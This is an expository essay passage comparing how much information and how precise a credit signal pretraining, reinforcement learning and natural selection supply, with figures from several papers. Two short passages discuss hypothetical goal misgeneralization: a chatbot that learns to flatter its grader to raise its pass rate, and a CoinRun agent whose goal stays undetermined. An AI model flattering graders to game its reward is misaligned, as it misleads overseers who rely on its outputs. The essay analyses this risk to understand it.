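Ord checks his figure of 3 bits per token against GPT-4, which he takes to have about 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ tokens of training data. He estimates its capacity at 3 × 10¹³ bits, or 3 bits per token, and is surprised by how well the two figures agree. But his estimate assumes 30 bits per parameter, close to the full size of a 32-bit number. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, GPT-4's capacity falls to 0.36 bits per token, and Llama's is only about 0.002. The agreement is therefore poor evidence that networks absorb most of the information available in pretraining.

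### What a pass or a fail is worth

In the RL that developers use for mathematics and programming, the model writes a long answer and a program checks the result. Suppose that the only marks are pass and fail, and that the model passes a fraction p of the time. One episode then yields on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

If p is the model's probability of passing, a pass/fail result gives an average of 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at p = 0.1, and 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. At p = 0.01, a pass gives 6.6 bits but happens only about once in a hundred attempts, and the 99 fails give about 0.015 bits each. A hundred attempts therefore yield about 8 bits, compared with 100 bits for a problem that the model solves half the time. At p = 0.99 the average is again 0.08 bits per episode, because the model almost always passes.

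An untrained model learns very slowly by guessing. Suppose it has to find the one right token among 100,000. Pretraining shows it the token, which provides 16.6 bits. In reinforcement learning (RL), it guesses and nearly always fails, so each guess provides about 0.00018 bits, roughly 90,000 times less. Developers therefore pretrain a model first and use RL once it succeeds some of the time.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the final layer. If the pretrained model gives the right answer with a small probability α, the number of graded attempts that RL needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. A problem the model solves once in a million attempts therefore needs about a thousand times as many graded attempts as one it solves once in a thousand.

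A pretrained model can't realistically guess a long answer it has no inkling of. If the answer has ten tokens and each could be any of 1,000, a blind guess is right once in 10³⁰ attempts. If a checker marks each token as the model writes it, the model can search for one token at a time, which takes about 10,000 guesses in all. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that such step-by-step rewards remove the exponential dependence on the answer's length.

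Finer-grained rewards can also carry more information. A grade with eight equally likely levels carries 3 bits. A 32-bit reward could in theory carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could usefully extract more than a few.

### Bits per token of RL

An episode can be long. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME, a mathematics competition, and its May 2025 version wrote about 23,000. Ord considers 10,000 tokens per episode reasonable for RL on reasoning in that period, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For programming tasks that take a person an hour and a half, he guesses a million tokens per episode, which is less than a millionth of a bit per token.

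These rates are 30,000 and 3 million times lower than the 3 bits per token in pretraining. According to Ord, the move to RL cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. He expects the gap to widen as developers train models on longer tasks. An agent that works for a month and then receives a single mark would learn at most one bit that month.

All of these numbers are upper bounds. As Ord points out, a higher bound for pretraining does not guarantee that a model learns more from it, since the model may leave much of the information it receives unused.

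### 320,000 bits and 26 bytes

Experiments that train only a small set of parameters support the idea that RL puts little information into a network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained network and trains a much smaller set of added parameters, called an adapter. The adapter's size depends on a setting called the rank. If training has to store more information than the adapter can hold, performance should drop.

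Thinking Machines compared adapters of different ranks with training the whole network. When models learned from example answers, small adapters matched full training at first and then fell behind, and lower-rank adapters fell behind sooner. In RL on mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters did as well as full training.

The company had expected this result, based on a calculation of how much information training supplies. One of its runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 3 million parameters, far more than it needs to store 320,000 bits. The same calculation gives 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. One bit per attempt is the maximum, so the true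 figures are lower. At a 10% pass rate, for example, the 320,000 attempts would have supplied about 150,000 bits.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tried to find out how small an adapter can get. They reason that k attempts at a problem supply at most k·H(R) bits of useful information, where H(R) is the entropy of the reward R. The attempts contain far more information than that because each is a long string of tokens, but the model generated those tokens itself, and without the rewards they don't show what works.

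The adapter changes the network only along a few fixed, randomly chosen directions, and training sets the size of the change along each. With 13 trained parameters, RL raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Training on worked solutions with the same 13 parameters reached only 83%. With 120 parameters, RL reached 95% and training on worked solutions reached 84%.

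Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits (26 bytes). The run made three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, producing 90,000 marks, but training can have stored at most 208 bits of information from those marks in the network.

The size of the improvement on GSM8K is uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives the untrained model's score as 88%, not 76%. There is better evidence from six sets of harder mathematics problems, where training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training the whole network raised it to 55.2%, so training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the full gain.

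Twenty-six bytes, enough for about five words of English, is too little to hold a method for solving mathematics problems. The pretrained network must already have contained the method, and RL made it use the method more often. Similarly, asking a bilingual colleague to answer in French changes every word of the answer, though the request only selects between two languages the colleague already speaks. The paper notes that Qwen models may have been trained on similar problems in pretraining, which would make this easier.

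### Relevant and total information

Ord's ratio counts all bits equally, whatever they are about. Much of the information in pretraining is useless for any particular task, and Ord gives the example of the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Whether an anonymous writer chose "yeah" or "yes" is noise to a developer who wants correct proofs. A pass or fail mark in RL, however, is about what the developer rewards. RL could therefore deliver a millionth as many bits per token as pretraining and still do more for success at the task, because nearly all of pretraining's bits are about something else.

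*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* describes how RL might separate relevant features of a solution from irrelevant ones. Suppose a model attempts a problem 32 times. Some attempts open with "Let's" and others with "First", but the opening is unrelated to whether they pass. Over many problems, the pushes towards either opening cancel out. Checking the arithmetic is correlated with passing, so the pushes towards it add up. A worked solution doesn't indicate which parts matter, so the model has to imitate the opening as faithfully as the arithmetic. This would explain why learning from worked solutions takes a larger adapter.

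This account also fits the difference between RL on language models and older RL from scratch. A pretrained model that solves a tenth of its problems needs only a few more bits to solve most of them. A network with random parameters has to learn everything from the reward, including how to see or read, and this is very slow because the reward provides only a few bits at a time.

RL may teach a narrower range of abilities than pretraining does. Ord attributes RL's success to its teaching narrow tasks in great depth. He recalls that when DeepMind trained agents on Atari games, learning one game usually interfered with learning another. Next-token pretraining covers subjects as different as fashion advice and Ming dynasty politics, so it brought improvements in areas that nobody had targeted. Ord expects fewer such surprises from RL. His hypothesis is about abilities, but it is compatible with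 the view that RL's few bits are more relevant to the task at hand.

The distinction between relevant and total information also applies to goals. A sample favours one goal over another only if networks with those goals would score differently on it. If the coin is always at the end of the level, a million CoinRun episodes contain no information about whether to steer towards the coin or the end, although the agent can learn something about running and jumping from each episode.

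A tiny share of the bits may also be enough to determine which goal a network learns. Suppose one chatbot aims to solve users' problems and another aims to please the grader. Both pass half the time, except that in 1% of episodes flattery raises the pass rate to 60%. In a run of 5.3 million episodes, their pass rates would differ in only 53,000, and the flatterer would pass about 5,300 more times. This would barely change the total number of bits, since a 60% pass rate yields 0.97 bits per episode instead of 1. The total would be the same if flattery lowered the pass rate to 40% instead.

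The raw number of bits therefore does not measure selection pressure on goals. Pretraining text teaches a network a lot about what people want, but the loss measures only how well the network predicts their words. RL can affect goals even with few bits, because picking one of a thousand goals that a pretrained network can already represent takes only about 10 bits.

### Counts and compute side by side

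For the human line, 80,000 generations at an effective population size of 10,000 amount to 800 million births. The ceiling of 1,440 bits per generation then allows about 115 million bits in total, or 0.14 bits per birth.

The usual estimate of the computation behind evolution comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which tries to predict how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Cotra assumes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any one time, a number based on nematode worms, and that the average nervous system performed about 10,000 FLOP per second, which gives a total of 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons appeared, about 600 million years ago, that adds up to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

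*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that the report's headline forecast, which centred on the 2050s, is no longer plausible. The estimate for evolution does not depend on that forecast, but it covers only brains, while bodies and surroundings also affected which animals survived. According to *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022), the estimate could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects criticisms, including Jennifer Lin's that the estimate is too low because it omits the search for a suitable architecture, and Marius Hobbhahn's that it is too high because evolution searches inefficiently. Cotra also thinks that animal populations were far larger than an efficient search would need, and that fitness was often a noisy signal.

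Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, lists Grok 4 as the largest known AI training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. Such figures are often estimates, and where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI has estimated compute from a model's benchmark scores. More computation does not always mean a better model. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. A reply to the post points out that, since the statement covers only "most" models, the strongest ones may have used more.

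Cotra estimates that animal brains together performed about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, which would match the compute of Grok 4's entire training run in 50 seconds. She puts a single human brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 10²⁴ FLOP over its first 32 years, so Grok 4's training used as much compute as about 500 such lives. She gives a figure of about 10²³ FLOP for the RL training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II.

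The table combines these figures. The number of pretraining updates assumes batches of 15 million tokens. The second compute figure for evolution counts 10,000 human brains over 2 million years.

| | Human evolution | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals or samples | 8 × 10⁸ births, using the population size in Hledík and colleagues | Morris and colleagues: 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens for Llama 3 8B | Thinking Machines: 5.3 × 10⁶ episodes for DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
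| Generations or updates | 80,000 generations of 25 years | 1 million updates, at the assumed batch size | Thinking Machines: 10,400 updates |
| Bits per unit | At most 0.14 per birth, from the theorem of Hledík and colleagues | Ord: at most 16 per token early on, about 3 later | Thinking Machines: about 1 per episode, the maximum for pass or fail |
| Total bits on offer | At most 1.2 × 10⁸ | About 4.5 × 10¹³, at 3 bits per token | At most 5.3 × 10⁶ |
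| Total compute | Cotra: 10⁴¹ FLOP for all animals since the first neurons; 6 × 10³² for the human line alone, at her rate per brain | Epoch AI: 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4's whole training run | Cotra: 10²³ FLOP for AlphaStar |

The totals are ceilings measured in bits, so they can be compared directly. Pretraining could supply nearly 400,000 times more bits than selection could have added to the human line, a lead too large for any plausible correction to reverse. Even the 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits that the 8-billion-parameter Llama could store are 250 times the evolutionary ceiling. It is unclear whether evolution or RL supplies more. The table gives evolution about 20 times more bits than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but at Kimura's rate of 0.29 bits per generation, the human line would have gained only 23,000 bits, about 1/200 of what that one RL run could supply.

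Births and episodes are reasonably comparable in bits per unit. Each provides at most about one bit, through a crude overall result for a long stretch of behaviour. A token is a different kind of unit because it comes with the right answer to a single small prediction.

Raw counts of births, tokens and episodes are not comparable. A birth begins decades of life, including much learning that is never stored in the genome, while a token takes a fraction of a second to process. Generations and updates are slightly more comparable, since both are sequential rounds of change. But the learning rate sets the size of an update, while the size of a generation's change depends on how much fitness varies.

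Training runs can be compared by compute because they perform the same kind of arithmetic on similar chips. However, the figures in the table come from different kinds of system, and Grok 4's total is not split between pretraining and RL. Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP for evolution counts the computation done by animals' nervous systems during their lifetimes, and most of those animals were not human ancestors. For example, the total includes the computation of a worm that died without offspring 300 million years ago, which had no effect on what humans want.

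## How precisely each process assigns credit

A process can use a score to improve a system only if it links the score to the parts responsible for it. In natural selection, each life yields one reproductive outcome for the whole genome, while gradient descent calculates a separate slope of the loss for every parameter of a network. In simplified models, random mutation and selection move in the same direction as gradient descent on average, but most of their movement is in directions that don't improve the score. How much this slows them down depends more on the shape of the fitness landscape than on the number of parameters.

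### One outcome or a billion slopes

Suppose a mouse carries one variant that strengthens its immune system and another that weakens its heart, and it leaves five offspring. That count does not show which variant helped, which hurt, or whether the mouse was lucky. Luck usually matters more than either variant, judging by field data from Bonnet and colleagues.

Gradient descent gets its slopes from backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer, starting from the loss. For example, a network with two parameters might multiply its input by w₁ and then by w₂. If the input is 1, w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 3, the output is 6. If the right answer is 5 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 1, and it rises at a rate of 2 × (6 − 5) = 2 as the output rises. The output rises twice as fast as w₂, so the slope for w₂ is 2 × 2 = 4. It rises three times as fast as w₁, so the slope for w₁ is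 2 × 3 = 6. Each parameter gets its own slope, which measures its effect on the loss through the rest of the network.

A network with a billion parameters needs the same two passes, one forward to get the output and one backward to get all the slopes. The main drawback is the extra memory this takes. In tests reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023), training with backpropagation took up to 12 times as much memory as just running the network.

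The slopes are exact only for the current batch of data and for very small changes. If changing ten parts of a network together would make it much better, but changing any one of them alone would make it worse, the slopes point away from the improvement. Natural selection has the same difficulty with organs that do nothing until all their parts are present.

### Estimating slopes from random changes

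An engineer who can run a network forwards but not backwards can still estimate its slopes, by changing all the parameters at random and seeing what happens to the loss. This is a useful halfway case between backpropagation and natural selection, because the mathematics is simple. The estimator that Malladi and colleagues use is

ĝ = z · [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / 2ε,

where L is the loss, θ is the list of d parameters, z is a list of d random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and ε is a small number. The fraction measures how steeply the loss rises in the direction z. Multiplying it by z then gives every parameter a share of the credit, whether or not that parameter had anything to do with the change.

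Suppose two parameters have slopes of 3 and −1, and a coin flip sets each entry of z to +1 or −1. If z is (+1, +1), the loss rises at a rate of 3 − 1 = 2, so the estimate is (2, 2). If z is (+1, −1), the rate is 3 + 1 = 4, so the estimate is (4, −4). The other two outcomes reverse both signs of z and give the same two estimates. Both estimates are wrong, and (2, 2) has the wrong sign for the second parameter, but their average is (3, −1), the gradient. In general, a parameter's own slope always enters its estimate with the right sign, while the other parameters' slopes enter with random signs and cancel out on average.

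The estimates are too long, however. The gradient (3, −1) has a squared length of 3² + 1² = 10. The two estimates have squared lengths of 8 and 32, which average 20, or twice as much. With d parameters the factor is d, and if the engineer averages the estimates from n random directions, it is

(d + n − 1)/n.

With a billion parameters and a single random direction, the estimate's mean squared length is a billion times the gradient's squared length, so the estimate is typically about 32,000 times as long as the gradient. Nearly all of the extra length is in irrelevant directions. To be sure that the loss falls on average, the engineer has to lower the learning rate by a factor of a billion, and without further assumptions training takes about a billion times as many steps. Reducing that factor to 2 would take about a billion random directions per step, so sampling would no longer save work.

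Each step of this method yields only one number about the loss, so Malladi and colleagues can record a 20,000-step training run of a model with 66 billion parameters in less than 0.1 megabytes. They need to save only a random seed, which regenerates all the random directions, and a two-byte number for each step.

Another measure of the waste is the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. It is typically about 1/√d (Wang, Markou and Campbell, 2025, *Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation*). For d = 10⁹ this is about 1 in 32,000, so a random mutation is typically within about two thousandths of a degree of a right angle to the most useful direction. *How to guess a gradient* (2023) therefore calls blind guessing impractical at this scale, and gets much better guesses by using the network's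 structure to narrow them down.

Trying more mutations helps little. The best of a million random mutations is only about five times better aligned with the useful direction than a typical one, with a cosine of about 1/6,500. Finding one with a cosine of 0.1 would take roughly e^5,000,000 mutations. *Hyper-ES* (2026) proves more generally that nearly all members of a population lie close to 90° from the useful direction unless the population grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

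Combining mutants works better than picking the best one. Evolution strategies are training methods that perturb a network's parameters at random and move towards the perturbations that score best, typically by taking a weighted average. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) calculates that averaging over more mutants leaves the expected useful movement unchanged, while the irrelevant movement shrinks with the square root of their number. With a realistic population of 30 mutants and 7 billion parameters, the network still moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every useful unit.

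### Why selection follows the gradient on average

Natural selection only keeps some variants and loses others, so it does not calculate the estimator above. A symmetry argument shows that it can still follow the gradient on average.

In a simple model of natural selection, a genome is a list of continuous numbers, and a fixed function assigns a fitness to each genome. A parent has two offspring with small random mutations, and the fitter one is more likely to become the next parent. Each mutation has a part along the fitness gradient and a sideways part at right angles to it. If the mutations are small enough, only the part along the gradient affects fitness. Opposite sideways mutations are therefore equally likely to survive, and the sideways parts average out to zero. An uphill mutation is more likely to survive than its downhill mirror image, so the average step points straight up the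 gradient.

The argument assumes that

- the fitness function never changes,
- the genome is continuous and has a fixed length,
- mutations are equally likely in all directions,
- mutations are infinitely small,
- the population has only one or two members, and
- there is no recombination.

None of these assumptions is quite true in nature. A variant of the argument drops the last two and allows a large population with recombination, provided that genes eventually mix through the whole population and each mutation either spreads to everyone or disappears. It still assumes that no new species form and that the fitness function is fixed. Real fitness often depends on the rest of the population. For example, parents who have sons tend to have more grandchildren when males are rare.

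Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, worked out the size of the steps for two selection rules. Both start with a single network and add a random number with standard deviation σ to each of its parameters. Under the strict rule, the network keeps a mutation only if the loss U does not rise. The average step is then

−(σ/√2π) · ∇U/|∇U|,

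where ∇U is the gradient and |∇U| its length. The direction is the same as in gradient descent, but the step has the same length on steep and gentle slopes. Under the lenient rule, the network also keeps some harmful mutations, with a probability of e^(−βΔU) for a mutation that raises the loss by ΔU. The average step is then −(βσ²/2)∇U, which is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

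They tested the strict rule on a network with 7,489 parameters, trained to reproduce a sine curve. Individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and averaging each parameter over 100 runs gave nearly the same values as gradient descent. With larger mutations, the two no longer matched. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) gives a precise condition for a related method. As the number of parameters d grows, the mutation of each parameter has to shrink faster than 1/√d, so that the total length of a mutation shrinks too.

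Although the averages agree, individual mutations are very noisy. For the network with 7,489 parameters, the formulas give an average useful movement of 0.4σ per attempted mutation and a typical sideways movement of about 61σ. Mutation can still make progress because useful steps add up while sideways steps partly cancel. After T attempts, the useful movement grows T-fold but the sideways movement only √T-fold. If the gradient kept pointing the same way, the two would be equal after about 23,000 attempts, or π times the number of parameters.

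### Curvature and effective rank

Sideways movement is harmless on flat ground but does harm where the ground curves upward, as when someone following a stream along a narrow valley keeps stumbling up the banks. Noise therefore slows mutation more when more directions are curved, and when they curve more strongly.

The Hessian is a table of these curvatures. Each entry is the rate at which the slope along one parameter changes as that parameter or another one changes. A bowl-shaped landscape with N parameters always has N perpendicular directions that together capture all of its curvature, with one number λ for each direction. The effective rank is the sum of these numbers divided by the largest. If three directions have curvatures of 10, 10 and 10, the effective rank is 3. If the curvatures are 10, 1 and 0.1, it is only 1.11, because the landscape is nearly flat in two of the three directions.

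Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, applies this to a parent network that has M mutated offspring and gives way to the best of them if that one is at least as good. With one offspring per generation, the average change in the loss is

−σ|∇U|/√2π + (σ²/4) Σλ.

The first term is the gain from movement along the gradient, and the second is the cost of stumbling up the banks. Small mutations gain little and large ones cost too much, so there is a best size in between. At that size, the algorithm is slower than gradient descent by a factor of

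2π · Σλ/λ_max,

which is 2π times the effective rank. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. It matters only through the sum of the curvatures.

In many neural networks, the loss curves sharply in a few directions and is almost flat in the rest. According to studies that Whitelam cites, the curvature in the k-th most curved direction is roughly proportional to k^(−a), with a between about 0.8 and 1.3. For a network with a billion parameters, his formula then gives the following slowdowns.

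| Curvature of the k-th direction | Effective rank | Slowdown compared with gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| The same in all directions | 1 billion | About 6 billion |
| Proportional to k^(−0.8) | 311 | About 2,000 |
| Proportional to k^(−1) | 21 | About 130 |
| Proportional to k^(−1.3) | 3.9 | About 25 |

A slowdown by a factor of 25 or even 2,000 is tolerable, but one of 6 billion is not. Having M offspring increases progress per generation by a factor of only about √(4π ln M) for large M, so a hundred offspring make it roughly seven times faster while using a hundred times the resources.

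Whitelam calls this a scaling argument, not a rigorous proof. It treats the landscape as a fixed bowl, which a real network's loss may not be, and his simulations used artificial bowls that meet this condition. It also assumes the best mutation size at every step, which requires mutations to shrink as the landscape flattens, and nothing adjusts an animal's mutation rate this precisely. The exponents come from neural networks, so there is no reason to expect the same ones in a mouse's fitness landscape.

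Malladi and colleagues had similarly concluded that if the loss has a low effective rank near the current parameters, their estimator's slowdown is proportional to that rank instead of to d. Measuring the effective rank of a large language model would have taken too much computation, but the theory would explain why their method could tune models with up to 66 billion parameters.

### Disputes about step size and noise

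People who compare evolution with AI training disagree about whether results like these make natural selection "equivalent" to stochastic gradient descent. Critics object first to the step size. At a fixed learning rate, gradient descent takes shorter steps as the slope gets gentler. In a model of selection, step length can vary with the slope in almost any way, depending on how selection responds to differences in fitness. This objection applies to the strict rule of Whitelam and colleagues, but not to their lenient rule, which has a constant learning rate.

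A more serious objection is that the two processes have different kinds of noise. In stochastic gradient descent, noise comes from the random choice of examples in each batch, so a batch with many huskies on snow changes the parameters that respond to snow together with those that respond to dogs. The noise therefore reflects patterns in the data, even in directions where the average slope is zero. Mutations in these models are independent, so in those directions the change in one parameter doesn't help predict the change in another.

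Critics also point out that the result is almost inevitable. If mutations are equally likely in every direction and infinitely small, only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another, so any method that selects better variants must follow it on average. By that standard, nearly every optimization method that does not calculate curvature would count as gradient descent. Yet engineers care about the differences between these methods because some train networks much faster than others.

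Defenders of the evolution analogy reply that practical training methods already depart from textbook gradient descent. Adam, a widely used method, rescales each parameter's step according to its past slopes, and few people would say that the analogy holds for plain gradient descent but fails for Adam. Defenders concede that nobody has shown the noise to be the same in evolution and training, but they expect that a richer model of evolution would make the two more similar. If the environment varied between generations, a drought would favour several traits at once, just as a training batch of huskies affects several parameters at once.

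The critics are right that "equivalent" is too strong. The proofs show that the two processes move in the same direction on average, under assumptions that real populations meet only roughly. Blind mutation can therefore follow a gradient, but the two processes may not find the same solutions, because the noise can be thousands of times larger than the useful movement and has a different structure.

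### The breeder's equation

Biologists have their own equation for how selection moves a population, and it assigns credit better than a single mutating network can. For several traits at once, it is

Δz = Gβ.

Here Δz is the change in the average traits from one generation to the next. β is the selection gradient, or how steeply the logarithm of average fitness rises as each trait increases. G is a table of the heritable variation in each trait and how far the traits vary together.

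Suppose mice differ in leg length and arm length, each with a heritable variance of 1, and the same genes tend to lengthen both, with a covariance of 0.8. If selection favours longer legs with a slope of 0.5 and arm length doesn't affect fitness, legs grow by 0.5 and arms by 0.4. If selection favours longer legs and longer arms equally, each with a slope of 0.5, both grow by 0.9. If it favours longer legs and shorter arms just as strongly, legs grow by only 0.1 and arms shrink by 0.1. Selection is equally strong in the last two cases, but the response is nine times larger when it favours lengthening both. A trait with no heritable variation doesn't respond to selection, however useful it would be.

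A population therefore does not usually move in the direction of steepest ascent. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) relates this to machine learning, where many methods multiply the gradient by a matrix that stretches some directions and shrinks others. Plain gradient descent scales all directions equally. Newton's method uses the inverse of the Hessian, which lengthens steps in flat directions and shortens them in curved ones. Adam rescales approximately, based on past gradients, and natural selection uses G. Frank describes his law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so it does not imply that G stretches the right directions.

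Shir and Yehudayoff (2018), in *On the Covariance-Hessian Relation in Evolution Strategies*, studied the winners among random mutants on a bowl-shaped landscape. As the population grows, the spread of the winners becomes proportional to the inverse of the Hessian, because mutants can move far in flat directions and still win. Selection can therefore sometimes pick up information about curvature that an ordinary gradient step does not use.

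G also acts as a learning rate. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (Ridenhour, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example in which a population's distance from the best trait value is multiplied by 1 − pa each generation, where p is the genetic variance and a is the curvature. If pa is 0.5, the distance halves each generation. If pa is 1.7, the population overshoots the best value but still converges on it. If pa is above 2, the population moves further away every generation, just as gradient descent does when the learning rate is too high. Overshooting never happens in a standard model of selection for an intermediate trait value, so Ridenhour's bound is relevant to sharply curved landscapes but doesn't describe typical animals. A population can also stop short of the peak if variation in some direction runs out too quickly.

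### How recombination separates genes

A population can respond to β because selection acts on differences among many animals at once, and sexual reproduction makes those differences much more informative. In a species that reproduces by cloning, a useful new mutation stays with the rest of the genome in which it arose. If that genome also carries genes for a weak heart, the mutation and those genes spread or disappear together, so selection acts only on their combined effect.

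Recombination breaks up the packages. After enough generations, the variant for a stronger immune system is found in mice with good and bad hearts, and in large and small mice. It spreads if its carriers leave more offspring on average than other mice. Random assignment does much the same thing in a clinical trial. It spreads the patients' other differences evenly between the groups, so doctors don't need to know everything about each patient.

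Suppose half of 10,000 mice carry a variant that raises their number of offspring by 1%, and that luck and other factors produce a standard deviation of 100% in the number of offspring. In any one generation, the difference between the two halves has a random error of about 2%, which is enough to hide the 1% advantage. Averaging over a hundred generations reduces the error to about 0.2%, and the advantage becomes clear. The same mice can test thousands of other variants at the same time.

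Selection in sexually reproducing populations therefore does not rate each genome purely as a unit, and it assigns credit more precisely than a single outcome for billions of bases would suggest. It is still much coarser than backpropagation. Genes that are close together on a chromosome rarely separate, so a mildly harmful variant can spread because it sits next to a useful one. Selection also credits a gene for its average effect in the present population, even if the gene helps in some genetic backgrounds and hurts in others. Most importantly, selection tests only variants that some animal carries, whereas backpropagation gives a slope even for a parameter that has never varied.

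"Sexual selection" in its usual biological sense is a different matter, namely competition for mates.

### Exact derivatives, shared scores

Reinforcement learning falls between backpropagation on a known answer and selection on a whole life. When a language model writes an answer and a checker scores it, the standard method, a policy gradient, raises the probability of what the model wrote if the score was better than expected, and lowers it otherwise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the simplest version as

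∇J ≈ (R − b) · Σ ∇ log π(yₜ),

where J is the expected reward, R is the reward for this answer, b is a baseline such as the model's usual reward on the problem, and π(yₜ) is the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote at position t.

Backpropagation calculates exactly how each parameter affects the probability of each token. The formula then multiplies all the derivatives by the same number, R − b, the reward minus a baseline. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the model solves the problem a quarter of the time, so b is 0.25. If the model writes 10,000 tokens and gets the right answer, training strengthens all of them with a weight of 0.75, including a wrong turn the model later corrected. If it fails because of a slip in the last line, training weakens all of them with a weight of 0.25, including 9,990 tokens of sound reasoning.

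The method thus uses trial and error to find good actions, but not to find parameter changes. A mutation in a billion-parameter network tests a billion random changes at once, whereas a 10,000-token answer tests 10,000 choices, most of which the pretrained model already makes sensibly. Over many attempts, good choices get more credit on average than irrelevant ones, for the same reason that useful genes spread through many genetic backgrounds. Like natural selection, the method can give credit only to variants that have occurred, which in this case are approaches the model has tried.

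Researchers have proposed many ways to divide credit more finely. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys 69 papers on the subject, with methods that assign credit to anything from single tokens to whole agents in a team. One long-standing approach trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partly finished attempt, and credits a step if it raises the prediction. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) traces how information passes between tokens to the final answer, and gives more credit to the tokens that carry most of that information.

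*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) deals with answers that get several scores. Its method replays the model's answer with and without the information that a particular checker uses, and measures how much the model's prediction changes at each token. Tokens where the prediction changes a lot get more of that checker's reward. In a database query, the choice of column may determine whether the query returns the right result, so that choice should get most of the credit. All of these methods replace a shared score with an estimate of how much each token contributed to it, and a bad estimate can strengthen the wrong tokens.

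### What finer credit changes

Precise credit makes training faster, by a factor that could be anywhere from tens to billions depending on curvature, and makes it harder for harmful parts to survive. Suppose a group of parameters makes a network's predictions worse. Backpropagation computes a slope for every parameter in the group and for the connections into and out of it. Gradient descent can then weaken all of them in the same step, even if nearby parameters are useful. In natural selection, a harmful gene can survive because it is close to a useful one on the same chromosome. In a population of 10,000, a variant that lowers fitness by one part in 100,000 may even spread to everyone by genetic drift.

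This protection is incomplete. In very flat regions, slopes can be too small to change anything during training. Many developers also cap the size of the gradient to keep training stable, which slows the removal of parts with very steep slopes. And a part that has no effect on the loss has a slope of zero, so the gradient doesn't change it, whether it is harmless or would matter only in situations outside the training data. Weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks all parameters, can shrink such parts away, much as mutation degrades the eyes of moles.

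Precise credit assignment does not change which score the process improves. Suppose an agent in the CoinRun game steers by the sum of a times the direction of the coin and b times the direction of the end of the level. As long as the coin is always at the end, the two directions are the same, so the score has the same slope with respect to a and b. Gradient descent therefore changes both by the same amount at every step, and a − b keeps its initial value. Under random mutation, a − b would drift randomly. In both cases the score has no influence on a − b, which determines where the agent goes once the coin is moved.

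When two goals earn different scores, precise credit assignment makes the network follow the score more closely, including where the score is wrong. If a grader slightly prefers flattery, a small and noisy population might never respond to that preference, but gradient descent, given enough episodes, adjusts every parameter that makes the model more flattering.

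## What passes through the genome and what does not

Gradient descent sets a network's connections directly, whereas natural selection shapes a brain only through the genome. The genome does not record what the brain learns, and it is far too small to list the brain's connections, a limit neuroscientists call the genomic bottleneck. These facts explain much of why people do not pursue genetic fitness, and they are only partly true of today's AI systems.

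### Less than a gigabyte for 100 trillion connections

The 3 billion bases of the human genome could hold 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) compares this capacity with the size of the brain's wiring diagram. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each. Specifying which of the 10¹¹ neurons a connection targets takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. A list of 10¹⁴ connections would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even without recording the strength of each connection.

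Much of the genome also appears to do nothing. Comparisons between mammals suggest that selection preserves only about a tenth of human DNA. That leaves about 75 megabytes to specify the whole body, so the list of the brain's connections is about 6 million times too long to fit.

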